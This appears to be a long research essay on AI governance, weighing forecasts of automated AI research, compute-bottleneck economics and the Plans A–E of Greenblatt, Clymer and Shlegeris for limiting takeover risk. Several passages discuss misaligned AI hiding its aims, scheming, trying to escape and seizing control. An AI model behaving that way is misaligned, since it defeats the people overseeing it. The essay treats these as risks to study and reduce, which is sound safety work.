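AI appears to have been behind Hobbhahn's forecast in early 2025 and to be well ahead of it now. But the comparison makes the models look better than they should. Hobbhahn meant tasks that AI can do reliably, while METR's figure is based on a 50 percent success rate, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is shorter. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out much of a researcher's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. At the current rate, the horizon would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, or almost seven working weeks. A system that could complete half of all seven-week programming projects would be very capable, but it wouldn't necessarily replace a top researcher.

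METR's assessment of a leading model supports this caution. METR (2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that forecasts based on such measurements greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon for the same models. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he found that the gap was growing. If he is right, METR's curve is not a sound basis for predicting when research will be automated.

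The strongest recent case for 2027 depends less on that curve. METR also estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Mainly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought their forecasts forward in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think it likely that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company in 2027 would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. This milestone is at least as demanding as Hobbhahn's.

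The 2027 date is still uncertain. Less than three months before the forecasters inferred this acceleration, even their most aggressive forecast gave it less than a 4 percent chance. Their different methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Anyone who accepts their forecast should put more weight on fast controls. If 2027 gets 60 percent of the probability, the reporting duty leads the treaty by 1.9 to 1.4. Greenblatt's latest estimate, a little under 30 percent by the start of 2029, favors the treaty, which would lead by about 2.3 to 1.9 even if all of that probability fell in 2027.

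Neither forecast justifies leaving out every compute control. Lack of time can explain why Hobbhahn's plan has no treaty, but it doesn't explain why the plan also has no reporting requirement.

Slow controls can still be useful under an early forecast if something else can delay the dangerous system. Lifland and colleagues responded to their new forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the illustrative scores, a pause that moved the dangerous system from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would raise the treaty's value from 0.1 to 1.8. Much of the benefit of a quick measure that delays the system may therefore come from the slower measure it makes possible.

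The argument that compute controls would come too late was also weaker when researchers began publishing these plans. If governments had ordered safeguards in new chips in June 2023, when Karnofsky published his playbook, the first protected chips would have gone on sale between mid-2025 and mid-2027. Assuming the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, about 90 percent of it would have had the safeguards by the end of 2027 if sales had begun at the earlier date, and 37 percent if they had begun at the later one.

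## Whether limiting compute still slows AI that improves itself

Even if AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, a compute treaty that takes effect two years later is not necessarily too late. If more capable systems still need many more chips, the treaty can restrain them. But if AI gets far beyond human ability in those two years by improving its own software, the treaty will be too late, and a cap on chips might not have prevented this even if it had been in force from the start.

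The date human-level AI arrives determines which compute controls can be ready, but their effectiveness depends on how fast AI improves afterward and whether that progress depends on chips. Controls could achieve more if human-level AI arrived in 2027 and then improved only as fast as new data centers opened than if it arrived in 2035 and improved a thousandfold within a year on existing machines.

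In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn forecast that algorithms would improve "super-exponentially" in 2028, once companies had automated researchers, though hardware would still impose some limits. He noted the opposing view of Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that a hardware shortage might slow AI's self-improvement. Hobbhahn thought this was possible but found improvement through software alone plausible.

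### From automated researchers to faster progress

Software-only acceleration is rapid AI progress from AI systems improving algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could begin. A company trains a system that does AI research as well as an expert, then runs many copies of it. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models doing research tasks in one benchmark used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

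These automated researchers then find better algorithms, which make the next generation more capable or let it run on less compute. The same chips can then do more research, so the next improvement comes sooner. A similar loop exists for hardware, but it is much slower because people have to build factories and data centers.

Several things could stop the loop from speeding up. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues use historical data to test the first. Their central estimates for three areas of AI are that software quality doubles 1.2 to 1.9 times for each doubling of research labor. Anything above one is enough for acceleration if AI does all the research and there are no other bottlenecks. But the estimates are very uncertain,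 and the plausible range extends below one for two of the three areas.

If the estimates are right, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation leaves out the compute that experiments need, but chips still matter because the automated researchers run on them. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to research labor raised to the power of 1.4. A developer with half as many chips for its AI researchers would therefore progress 38 percent as fast at any given level of software, and the 17 months would become about 45. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the 17 months would become 34.

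In this model, limiting chips delays the acceleration by 17 to 28 months but doesn't prevent it. Carl Shulman's formula gives a developer with half the resources a delay of six months, because it assumes a fixed growth rate. When AI does the research, a developer with fewer chips also grows more slowly, which lengthens the delay.

### Research output when chips are fixed

The main dispute is about experiments. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function:

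Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, or the pace of software progress. K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor by people and AI, and *a* sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent *r* determines how well one input can replace the other, which economists usually report as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), called substitutability here. If it is below one, compute and labor are complements and a shortage of either holds back research, while if it is above one, enough labor can make up for a lack of compute.

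Let *a* be 0.5 and set today's K, L and Y to 1. If *r* is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/r). With *r* at −1, this limit is 2, so even unlimited AI labor can only double the pace of progress. With *r* at −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

| *r* | Substitutability | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labor | With unlimited labor and half the compute |
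|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If *r* is −1, a chip cap that froze research compute at its present level would keep progress below twice today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers a company had. Progress would later slow as ideas became harder to find.

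If *r* is −0.2, the same freeze would let progress reach up to 32 times today's pace, or a year's progress in about 11 days. To hold progress to today's pace, a government would have to cut research compute to a thirty-second of its present level. A freeze would not be enough by itself, but it would still help, because a company would need far more than a million times today's labor to get close to that 32-fold ceiling.

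Whenever *r* is negative, a cut in compute has a larger effect after research is automated, because abundant labor makes chips the scarce input. Halving K today would reduce research output by about 30 percent if *r* is −0.2 and by a third if *r* is −1. With unlimited labor, it would reduce output by half in both cases.

The table also understates the effect of a general cut in chips, because it treats labor as needing no compute. If AI does nearly all the research and a government halves the chips for both experiments and AI researchers, K and L both halve, and so does Y, whatever the value of *r*.

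A limit on the size of training runs would slow self-improving AI much less than export controls or limits on chip production, which affect every use of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. The use of compute to run AI researchers is also growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict most of this activity unless companies needed experiments nearly as large as those runs.

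### How easily labor replaces compute

Epoch AI applied an estimate from American manufacturing to the dispute. The substitutability of labor and capital in manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such figures make compute look more limiting than it is. Estimates from across the economy put *r* between −1.2 and −0.15, but they usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by only about a factor of two. Automation could change it by a factor of a million. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers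 was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Over longer periods, companies also reorganize to use more of whatever they have most of. A factory might take years to do this, but AI researchers might find ways within weeks to work with fewer experiments. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or look for improvements that need no large experiments.

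Forethought's most direct reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that these need more compute as models grow. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

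Forethought concluded that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This rests partly on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. That judgment comes close to assuming the answer, because the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well compute and researchers' labor substitute for each other in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages during this period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute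 per employee.

They did, and the estimated substitutability was 2.58. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6. At that value there is no ceiling, and a shortage of compute for experiments can't stop the acceleration. But Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

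The same data therefore support both sides, depending on what researchers need from an experiment. Whitfill and Wu got similar pairs of results when they used only DeepMind's data or left out 2024. But the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. That would imply a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace if *a* is 0.5.

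A more serious weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The method relies on changes over time, so an error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed a lot, both results could be wrong. The second result is more vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes.

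The ceiling also depends on *a*, which Forethought set at 0.5 for its examples. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI split this money efficiently, compute's share, 59 percent, is a reasonable estimate of *a*. With *r* at −0.2, the ceiling then falls from 32 times today's pace to 14. Whitfill also warned that an acceleration could begin and then fade if compute became harder to replace.

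Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human researchers but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, Besiroglu and the AI Futures Project disagree most about a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

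Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could already speed up with no growth in compute or human labor. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress would speed up this way only if each one-point gain raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after models had gained 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought even this was probably too high.

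On these figures, freezing compute in 2026 would have made AI progress slow down over time. But AI's contribution to research is rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to fits this trend. AI companies were also adding chips during that acceleration, so it doesn't show what software could do alone.

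Forethought gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips would probably prevent an acceleration of that size.

### A better algorithm on fewer chips

All of these estimates describe improvements to roughly the kind of AI that companies build now. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued that someone may discover a different, far more efficient learning algorithm that can run on modest hardware. His main reason for thinking such an algorithm exists is the human brain, which learns from much less data than a language model and uses about as much power as a light bulb.

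If he is right, a chip registry would track the wrong machines. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips and 100 days to train with current methods. With an algorithm 10,000 times as efficient, one chip could train it in the same time. No government could find every machine with one such chip, and people already own more than enough chips to train the system.

The usual reply is that most algorithmic gains have depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements one at a time from small models to measure how much compute each had saved. Most had cut compute by less than half, and together the improvements they tested had cut it by less than a factor of ten.

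Much of the missing progress came from two changes that save more compute as models grow. The larger was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all leading language models now use. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers set higher performance targets. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes accounted for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

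Algorithms have therefore improved much less for a developer with few chips than the well-known estimates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold for very small training runs. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress." Such limits could also keep researchers from discovering some algorithms, because one that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

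This also weakens Forethought's argument based on the past decade. Algorithmic progress may have continued despite the falling number of near-frontier experiments because training runs were growing, which made existing ideas more valuable. A freeze on compute would remove that source of progress. Chan and colleagues similarly caution about their own calculation that estimates from years of rapid growth in compute probably overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

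But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models, and the largest figures are extrapolations. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. It does not test the effect of better training data, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

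The dependence on scale might also reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to develop methods that work best on few chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers facing a long-term limit on compute, or an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware, might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs. A chip cap could then slow progress at first but gradually encourage algorithms that make it less effective.

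Gundlach and colleagues measured past improvements, so their study can't refute Byrnes's argument about one that hasn't been made yet. Their finding that a few large design changes matter much more than many small refinements supports him in one respect, but the largest of those changes helped developers with the most compute. His argument is a reason to doubt that a chip cap would work indefinitely, and a weaker reason to expect the cap to fail in the first few years after AI can do research.

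### What to do if algorithms matter more

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post went further, arguing that governance is "more or less useless" if algorithms drive progress, timelines are short and almost anyone can train superhuman AI, because governments can't control who has the technology. The commenter would put nearly all the effort into alignment and making society easier to defend, especially against biological weapons, and would keep only minimal governance. If that is right, planners should mostly ignore this scenario when making governance decisions, since those decisions wouldn't affect how it turned out.

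Another commenter put the probability of that world at about 80 percent and didn't want to give up on it. This person had also warned that models already free to download might become dangerous with a little more training. As an example of cheap progress, a commenter linked to a reasoning model that cost $450 to train, but its developers had started from an existing model, so the figure excludes most of the compute behind it. A cap on future training runs can still limit how capable later models are, though it can't recall models that anyone can already download.

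Even if the 80 percent figure is right, it does not justify dropping compute controls. If the controls are useless in that scenario and fully effective otherwise, their expected value falls by four-fifths. The treaty that scored 2.0 earlier would then score 0.4, and it might still be worthwhile for a government that can pursue several measures at once.

Alignment research also loses much of its value if almost anyone can build superhuman AI, because a careful company can't make others use its methods. Defense is therefore the measure best suited to this scenario, but it is largely missing from Hobbhahn's plan.

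The case for concentrating on compute rests on the same expectation that AI will do the research. Research labor would no longer be scarce, leaving chips as the one major input a government could still withhold. The production function supports this argument as long as *r* is negative, because compute then matters more as labor becomes abundant. If *r* is above zero, cutting the compute for experiments has less and less effect, and a government must also limit the chips that run the AI researchers. The 2026 plan AI 2040: Plan A and its rivals have to take a position on whether the government must also restrain the algorithms themselves.

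Compute controls also have to account for software progress, which currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. A limit on the number of operations in a training run would have to fall about sixfold a year just to keep the most capable permitted model from improving. If software progress were ten times as fast, the limit would have to halve every two weeks, which is faster than any legislature or treaty body works.

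Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, oversee data centers that do automated AI research, and work with the centers' operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. None of these options depends on a fixed number. Governments would have to prepare these powers in advance, because events would move faster than normal policymaking. If companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, the compute controls most likely to be in force are export rules and reporting duties, and neither lets a government pause a workload that is already running.

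## Plans that tie compute controls to political will

How much a plan relies on compute controls can depend on what governments are willing to do. In October 2025, Greenblatt gave a different strategy for each of five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort on safety anywhere.

### Five levels of political will

| Plan | Who has to cooperate | Time gained for safety | Main work | Risk of AI takeover |
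|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Large investment in safety while AI improves slowly | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort | Between A and D |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly messy handoff | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of AI with limited compute, and preparing for a plausibly safe handoff | 45% |
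| E | Almost nobody | None | Raising political will | 75% |

Takeover means misaligned AI systems take control from people. Each percentage is Greenblatt's guess about the risk if the world ends up in that situation.

A handoff is the point when people let AI systems take over safety research and manage further AI development. If a company does this too early, it may give control to systems that are hiding their real aims, but if it waits too long, a less careful competitor may overtake it. With more time, the company can test its systems further before it has to trust them.

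We can infer the role of compute controls in each plan from who has to cooperate and for how long. Plan A's ten-year slowdown would fail if a major country could secretly keep building, so the plan needs something like a cap on compute, with inspectors to verify it. In Plan B, export controls could lengthen the American lead over China. But American companies would use up that lead by racing each other unless the government also limited them, so Plan B probably needs a domestic cap on compute as well as export controls.

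The company in Plan C uses up a lead it already has, so it needs no new controls, although existing export rules may have helped create that lead. Nobody in Plan D or E can impose controls on other developers.

### What a change in political will is worth

Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. His conclusion depends on both how likely each situation is and how dangerous it would be. To use invented probabilities, if Plan D has a 50 percent chance of occurring and a 45 percent risk of takeover, it contributes 22.5 percentage points to the overall risk. If Plan A has a 5 percent chance and a 7 percent risk, it contributes 0.35. Research that eliminated all the risk under Plan A would then do less good than research that cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44 percent.

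This is a good reason not to spend much on making Plan A safer, but people can also work on making Plan A more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces risk by 0.01 × (45 − 7), or 0.38 percentage points.

We can compare this with a technical advance that helps only under Plan D. If Plan D has probability *p* and the advance lowers the risk under that plan by *d* points, the advance lowers the overall risk by *p* × *d* points. The two are equally valuable when *d* = 0.38/*p*.

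Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. For the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that works out Plan A in detail, he estimated a takeover risk of about 19 percent under Plan A and left Plan D at about 45 percent. His earlier figure of 7 percent for Plan A now seems to require a nearly ideal version of the plan. The new estimate makes the risk under Plan A 58 percent lower than under Plan D, rather than 84 percent lower, and each percentage point of probability moved from D to A reduces the overall risk by 0.26 percentage points.

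| Probability of Plan D | Technical gain under D that matches a one-point shift to A, with A at 7% | Same, with A at 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 70% | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

To break even, technical research needs to cut the risk under Plan D by only a small amount, at most about 3 percent of that risk. If Plan D has a 50 percent chance, a research program that cut its risk from 45 to 40 percent would reduce overall risk as much as moving about seven points of probability to Plan A on the original estimates, or almost ten on the later ones. Advocates would find it very hard to achieve a shift that large if Plan A starts with a chance of only a few percent. But a campaign that moved one point would match a substantial piece of technical research.

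The comparison somewhat understates the value of technical research, because much of it would also reduce the risk under the other plans. Attributing the whole difference between Plans D and A to compute controls would overstate their effect, because governments that took the risk seriously enough to adopt Plan A would spend more on safety and enforce better practices as well as slowing development.

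Each percentage point of probability shifted from E to D lowers the overall risk by 0.30 percentage points. That is more than a shift from D to A would lower it on the later estimates, assuming Greenblatt still puts the risk under E at 75 percent. Shifting from E to D may also be much easier, since it requires a few committed employees at a company and no agreement between rival governments. This is probably the best argument for his emphasis on company staff.

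Greenblatt seems to think that better situations are still possible. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation he recorded with Shlegeris, he put the overall chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35 percent. This is below his estimate for Plan D, so he must expect a fair chance of something better. If every better future were as safe as his original Plan A, and no future were as bad as Plan E, the better futures would need a combined probability of about 26 percent. They would need more if some were riskier than Plan A. However, they may mostly be versions of Plan C, or futures in which AI never becomes capable enough to take over.

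Greenblatt put the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including seizures of power by people, at about 50 percent. A government that gathered most of the world's chips into one project might make an AI takeover less likely but a human takeover more likely. The 38-point difference between Plans A and D does not include that possible increase in the risk of a human takeover.

How quickly risk falls with added time also affects which compute controls deserve the most effort. Suppose half of the reduction in risk between D and A came from the first extra year. A control that gained one year would then reduce risk half as much as a ten-year agreement, so it should rank higher if it were more than twice as likely to happen. If most of the reduction came after several years, a planner should prefer the ten-year agreement even if it were much less likely.

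Some safety measures require a long delay. One is whole brain emulation, in which computers would run copies of human minds that could supervise AI at its own speed. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years of enormous effort after powerful AI arrived. That timeline fits easily within Plan A, but would be very hard to meet in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C. People who think alignment is extremely difficult doubt that even a careful ten-year slowdown would be enough.

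### A company that expects little help

Joshua Clymer used a similar judgment about political will to decide how fast a company should develop AI. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends that Magma, his imaginary responsible developer, improve its AI about as quickly as it can until AI triples the speed of research on AI software. Until then, the paper recommends that safety work slow the company by no more than about 5 percent.

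Clymer admitted that this sounds reckless. He argued that AI below this threshold is probably not capable enough to pose much extreme risk, and that political will is too low for a slowdown by Magma to persuade others to follow. A company near the frontier also gets more revenue, compute and influence, better AI to help with safety research, and more convincing demonstrations of danger.

If a government capped the compute every developer could use for training runs, Magma could slow down without losing its place, which would remove one reason to wait. The other reasons would still favor saving most of the delay for later, when AI has sped up safety research and each month allows much more of it. On this view, governments should prepare a cap now and make it bind when AI begins to speed up research.

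Clymer wanted Magma to aim for one of three outcomes once AI passes the threshold. His first choice was a coordinated pause. If other developers won't agree and Magma is not about to fall decisively behind, it should automate its research and hand over to trustworthy AI systems. If it is falling behind, it should stop improving its AI, let others overtake it, and spend its chips and staff time on safety. Clymer called this self-destruction, and thought the sacrifice might make the company's appeals for government action more credible.

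One commenter imagined that OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down after a dangerous incident and asked other companies not to train models above a certain amount of compute. The commenter guessed there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the most important developers would listen, but thought they would ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek if one of them did the same. A company may therefore have its best chance of getting a voluntary compute cap when it is ahead and has the most to lose. Another commenter suggested that a company should instead keep operating and spend everything it had left on safety research or lobbying.

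Clymer asked less of governments than of companies. He wanted agencies that specialize in breaking into computer systems to help test Magma's defenses, and warned that this collaboration could not wait until the last minute. He thought governments might become willing to mandate extreme security less than two years before AI became extremely dangerous, so he wanted research on how to add it quickly.

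The same reasoning applies to compute controls, although Clymer did not extend it to them. If political will emerges only two years before the danger, controls that take longer to develop will probably come too late unless someone has done much of the work beforehand. Clymer ranked possible preparations partly by how much they benefit from an early start. Chip safeguards and inspection methods should rank high by that standard.

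### When ten employees are concerned

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research with Greenblatt, planned for a company much less interested in safety than Magma. *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes four situations. In the most cautious, a developer wants less than a 1 percent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use. In the second, a reasonable developer is in too much of a hurry to be that careful. The third involves an unreasonable developer in a hurry, and the fourth is a war for survival in which people fear defeat as much as AI takeover.

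Shlegeris focused on the unreasonable developer, whose leaders talk about AI risk in general but don't take misalignment seriously, while ten of its employees do. This is roughly the situation Greenblatt later called Plan D. Shlegeris thought it could easily arise on short timelines, because at least one of several competing companies would probably be this careless.

The ten employees would try to produce concrete evidence of danger, put safeguards in place, and do alignment research so that the company could hand over to AI with as little risk as possible. They would have to choose measures that used few resources and did not get in their colleagues' way, because the company would otherwise cancel the measures or fire the employees. Outside researchers could help by developing techniques that the team could easily adopt.

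Compute appears in this plan only as the team's budget. Shlegeris imagined the team having 3 percent of the company's compute, and commenters argued about whether that was realistic. Greenblatt explained that ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1 percent, but could get more for projects that obviously benefit the company. A commenter citing experience at Google thought 0.3 percent was more likely, because the company would consider the team's work less useful than everyone else's. He also thought that almost every useful safeguard changes other people's work. Another commenter suspected that 3 percent was more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team before withdrawing the offer.

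If these critics are right, ten employees may achieve less than Greenblatt's estimates imply, which would make Plan D more dangerous than he estimated. If the risk under Plan D were 60 percent, for example, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce total risk by 0.53 points using his original estimate for Plan A, or 0.41 points using his later one. Doubts about what safety staff can do inside a careless company therefore strengthen the case for government action, including compute controls.

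Shlegeris did not ask governments for anything, but evidence from the ten employees could still change what governments are willing to do. If the employees caught their company's AI trying to escape, officials might take the risk more seriously than they would after another policy paper. But the company would have a strong reason to keep such evidence secret. One commenter warned that it might forbid publication or stop the research, and others expected it to keep safety staff away from its most important projects. Some of the people best placed to raise political will might therefore be unable to share what they knew.

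### Using AI to buy time

Buying time means delaying more dangerous AI so that people can do more safety work first. In 2024, Greenblatt proposed using AI itself to do this in his reply to Bowman's checklist. He thought the default plan should include a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI that could do human experts' work and AI far beyond human ability. People would first make the human-level systems trustworthy enough to take over. Those systems would then have more than three years to decide what to do next, including whether to delay further.

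Greenblatt wanted AI to make an agreement less burdensome and more attractive to governments. He had in mind improved satellite tracking and verification, which would make cheating harder. Rewards for joining and penalties for refusing could persuade countries to take part. Demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities would give officials a reason to accept the agreement's burdens.

He expected the government to become heavily involved later than it should, so he wanted companies to prepare without it. But he also pointed out that officials would probably ask the people writing these plans for advice when they decided to act. That is a reason to include compute controls even in a plan for a company, because a government that adopted the plan in a hurry might leave out any measure the plan omitted.

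In a rough roadmap for alignment research published in 2026, Greenblatt and a co-author applied the idea to a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The roadmap is for Plan C, but it also covers the case where the US government regulates its own AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. A domestic compute cap would fit both that case and Plan B.

The company would prepare until AI tripled the effective labor going into AI research. It would then use AI for safety work while continuing to improve the AI. When the systems could take over AI development and safety research, the company would pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing over the work. It would leave a little of the lead for the systems to use after the handoff. Gaining time matters throughout, but especially between the tripling of research labor and the handoff.

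Several suggestions for buying time are compute controls. AI could look for weaknesses in chip safeguards and design better ones. It could also search for secret data centers, or devise ways for a developer to prove what its chips had computed. An AI inspector might examine a rival's data center without revealing trade secrets by reporting only whether the rival was complying, a single bit of information. People could test much of this work by having one team try to cheat and another try to catch them.

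Compute controls would then be one of the first products of powerful AI. This may explain why someone who values them would not rank them near the top of the work for people to do today. A human team has less reason to spend three years designing a verification system if AI will soon design one in a week.

However, the systems may become useful for this work too late. The roadmap warns that AI might not help much with many ways of buying time until well after it has tripled the labor going into AI research. Even a perfect design for a chip safeguard would have to be manufactured, and a 12-month lead does not leave enough time for that. AI could analyze satellite images or write inspection software much faster, but governments would still have to negotiate access to each other's data centers.

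Greenblatt's estimates for safety research show why calendar time remains valuable. He guessed that AI would make safety research about three times as fast, on average, over the period when its boost to AI research labor rose from threefold to 15-fold. In one estimate, he calculated the safety research speedup by raising the labor multiplier to the power of 0.6, which gives about 5.1 when the labor boost is 15-fold. At that speed, a nine-month pause would allow almost four years' worth of safety research, and Plan A's ten years would allow about 51 years' worth.

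These totals still overstate what a short pause can achieve. If people have to understand and check the research before they trust it, that checking may become the bottleneck. Lengthening the pause by months would then help much more than adding AI researchers.

Even a successful handoff would not solve the problem of other developers. The roadmap suggests that the leading company's AI could give away its alignment methods, which would work if they took few enough resources for rivals to use. If they took too many, the AI would have to stay ahead of its rivals indefinitely or get governments to restrain them. Plan C can therefore postpone limits on other developers until after the handoff, but it does not remove the need for them.

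Greenblatt and his co-author thought a misaligned AI takeover was arguably the most likely outcome under this plan. They wanted a company that caught its AI scheming to use the evidence to push governments toward Plan A, but warned that even good evidence might not persuade governments to coordinate.

### Whether political will can be raised

*The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) criticizes this way of planning for treating political will as fixed when people can deliberately raise it. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, and acknowledged a personal interest in the conclusion. The author argued that people know many measures that would reduce the risk but are not using them, so another proposal would add little. The author recommended targeting the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy, most of whom, in the author's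 view, do not yet believe in the problem.

The author had some evidence that few people were doing advocacy. US AI governance had about 203 full-time staff in research and 56 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The author suggested having at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Equal numbers would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy.

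There are also signs that opinion can change. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so within about 15 months. But by one count only about three members had proposed serious legislation, and talking about a risk is much easier than limiting the country's most valuable companies. In Canada, one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI organized a cross-party group of legislators, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

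Greenblatt's framework is less fatalistic than the criticism suggests. His plans describe what to do at a given level of political will without requiring anyone to accept that level. Raising political will is the main work in Plan E and the purpose of the first task that Shlegeris gave his ten employees, and the roadmap includes it as a way to buy time. But the criticism does reveal a gap in Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D. That advice depends on how hard it is to move the world from one plan to another, which his probabilities for the plans don't measure.

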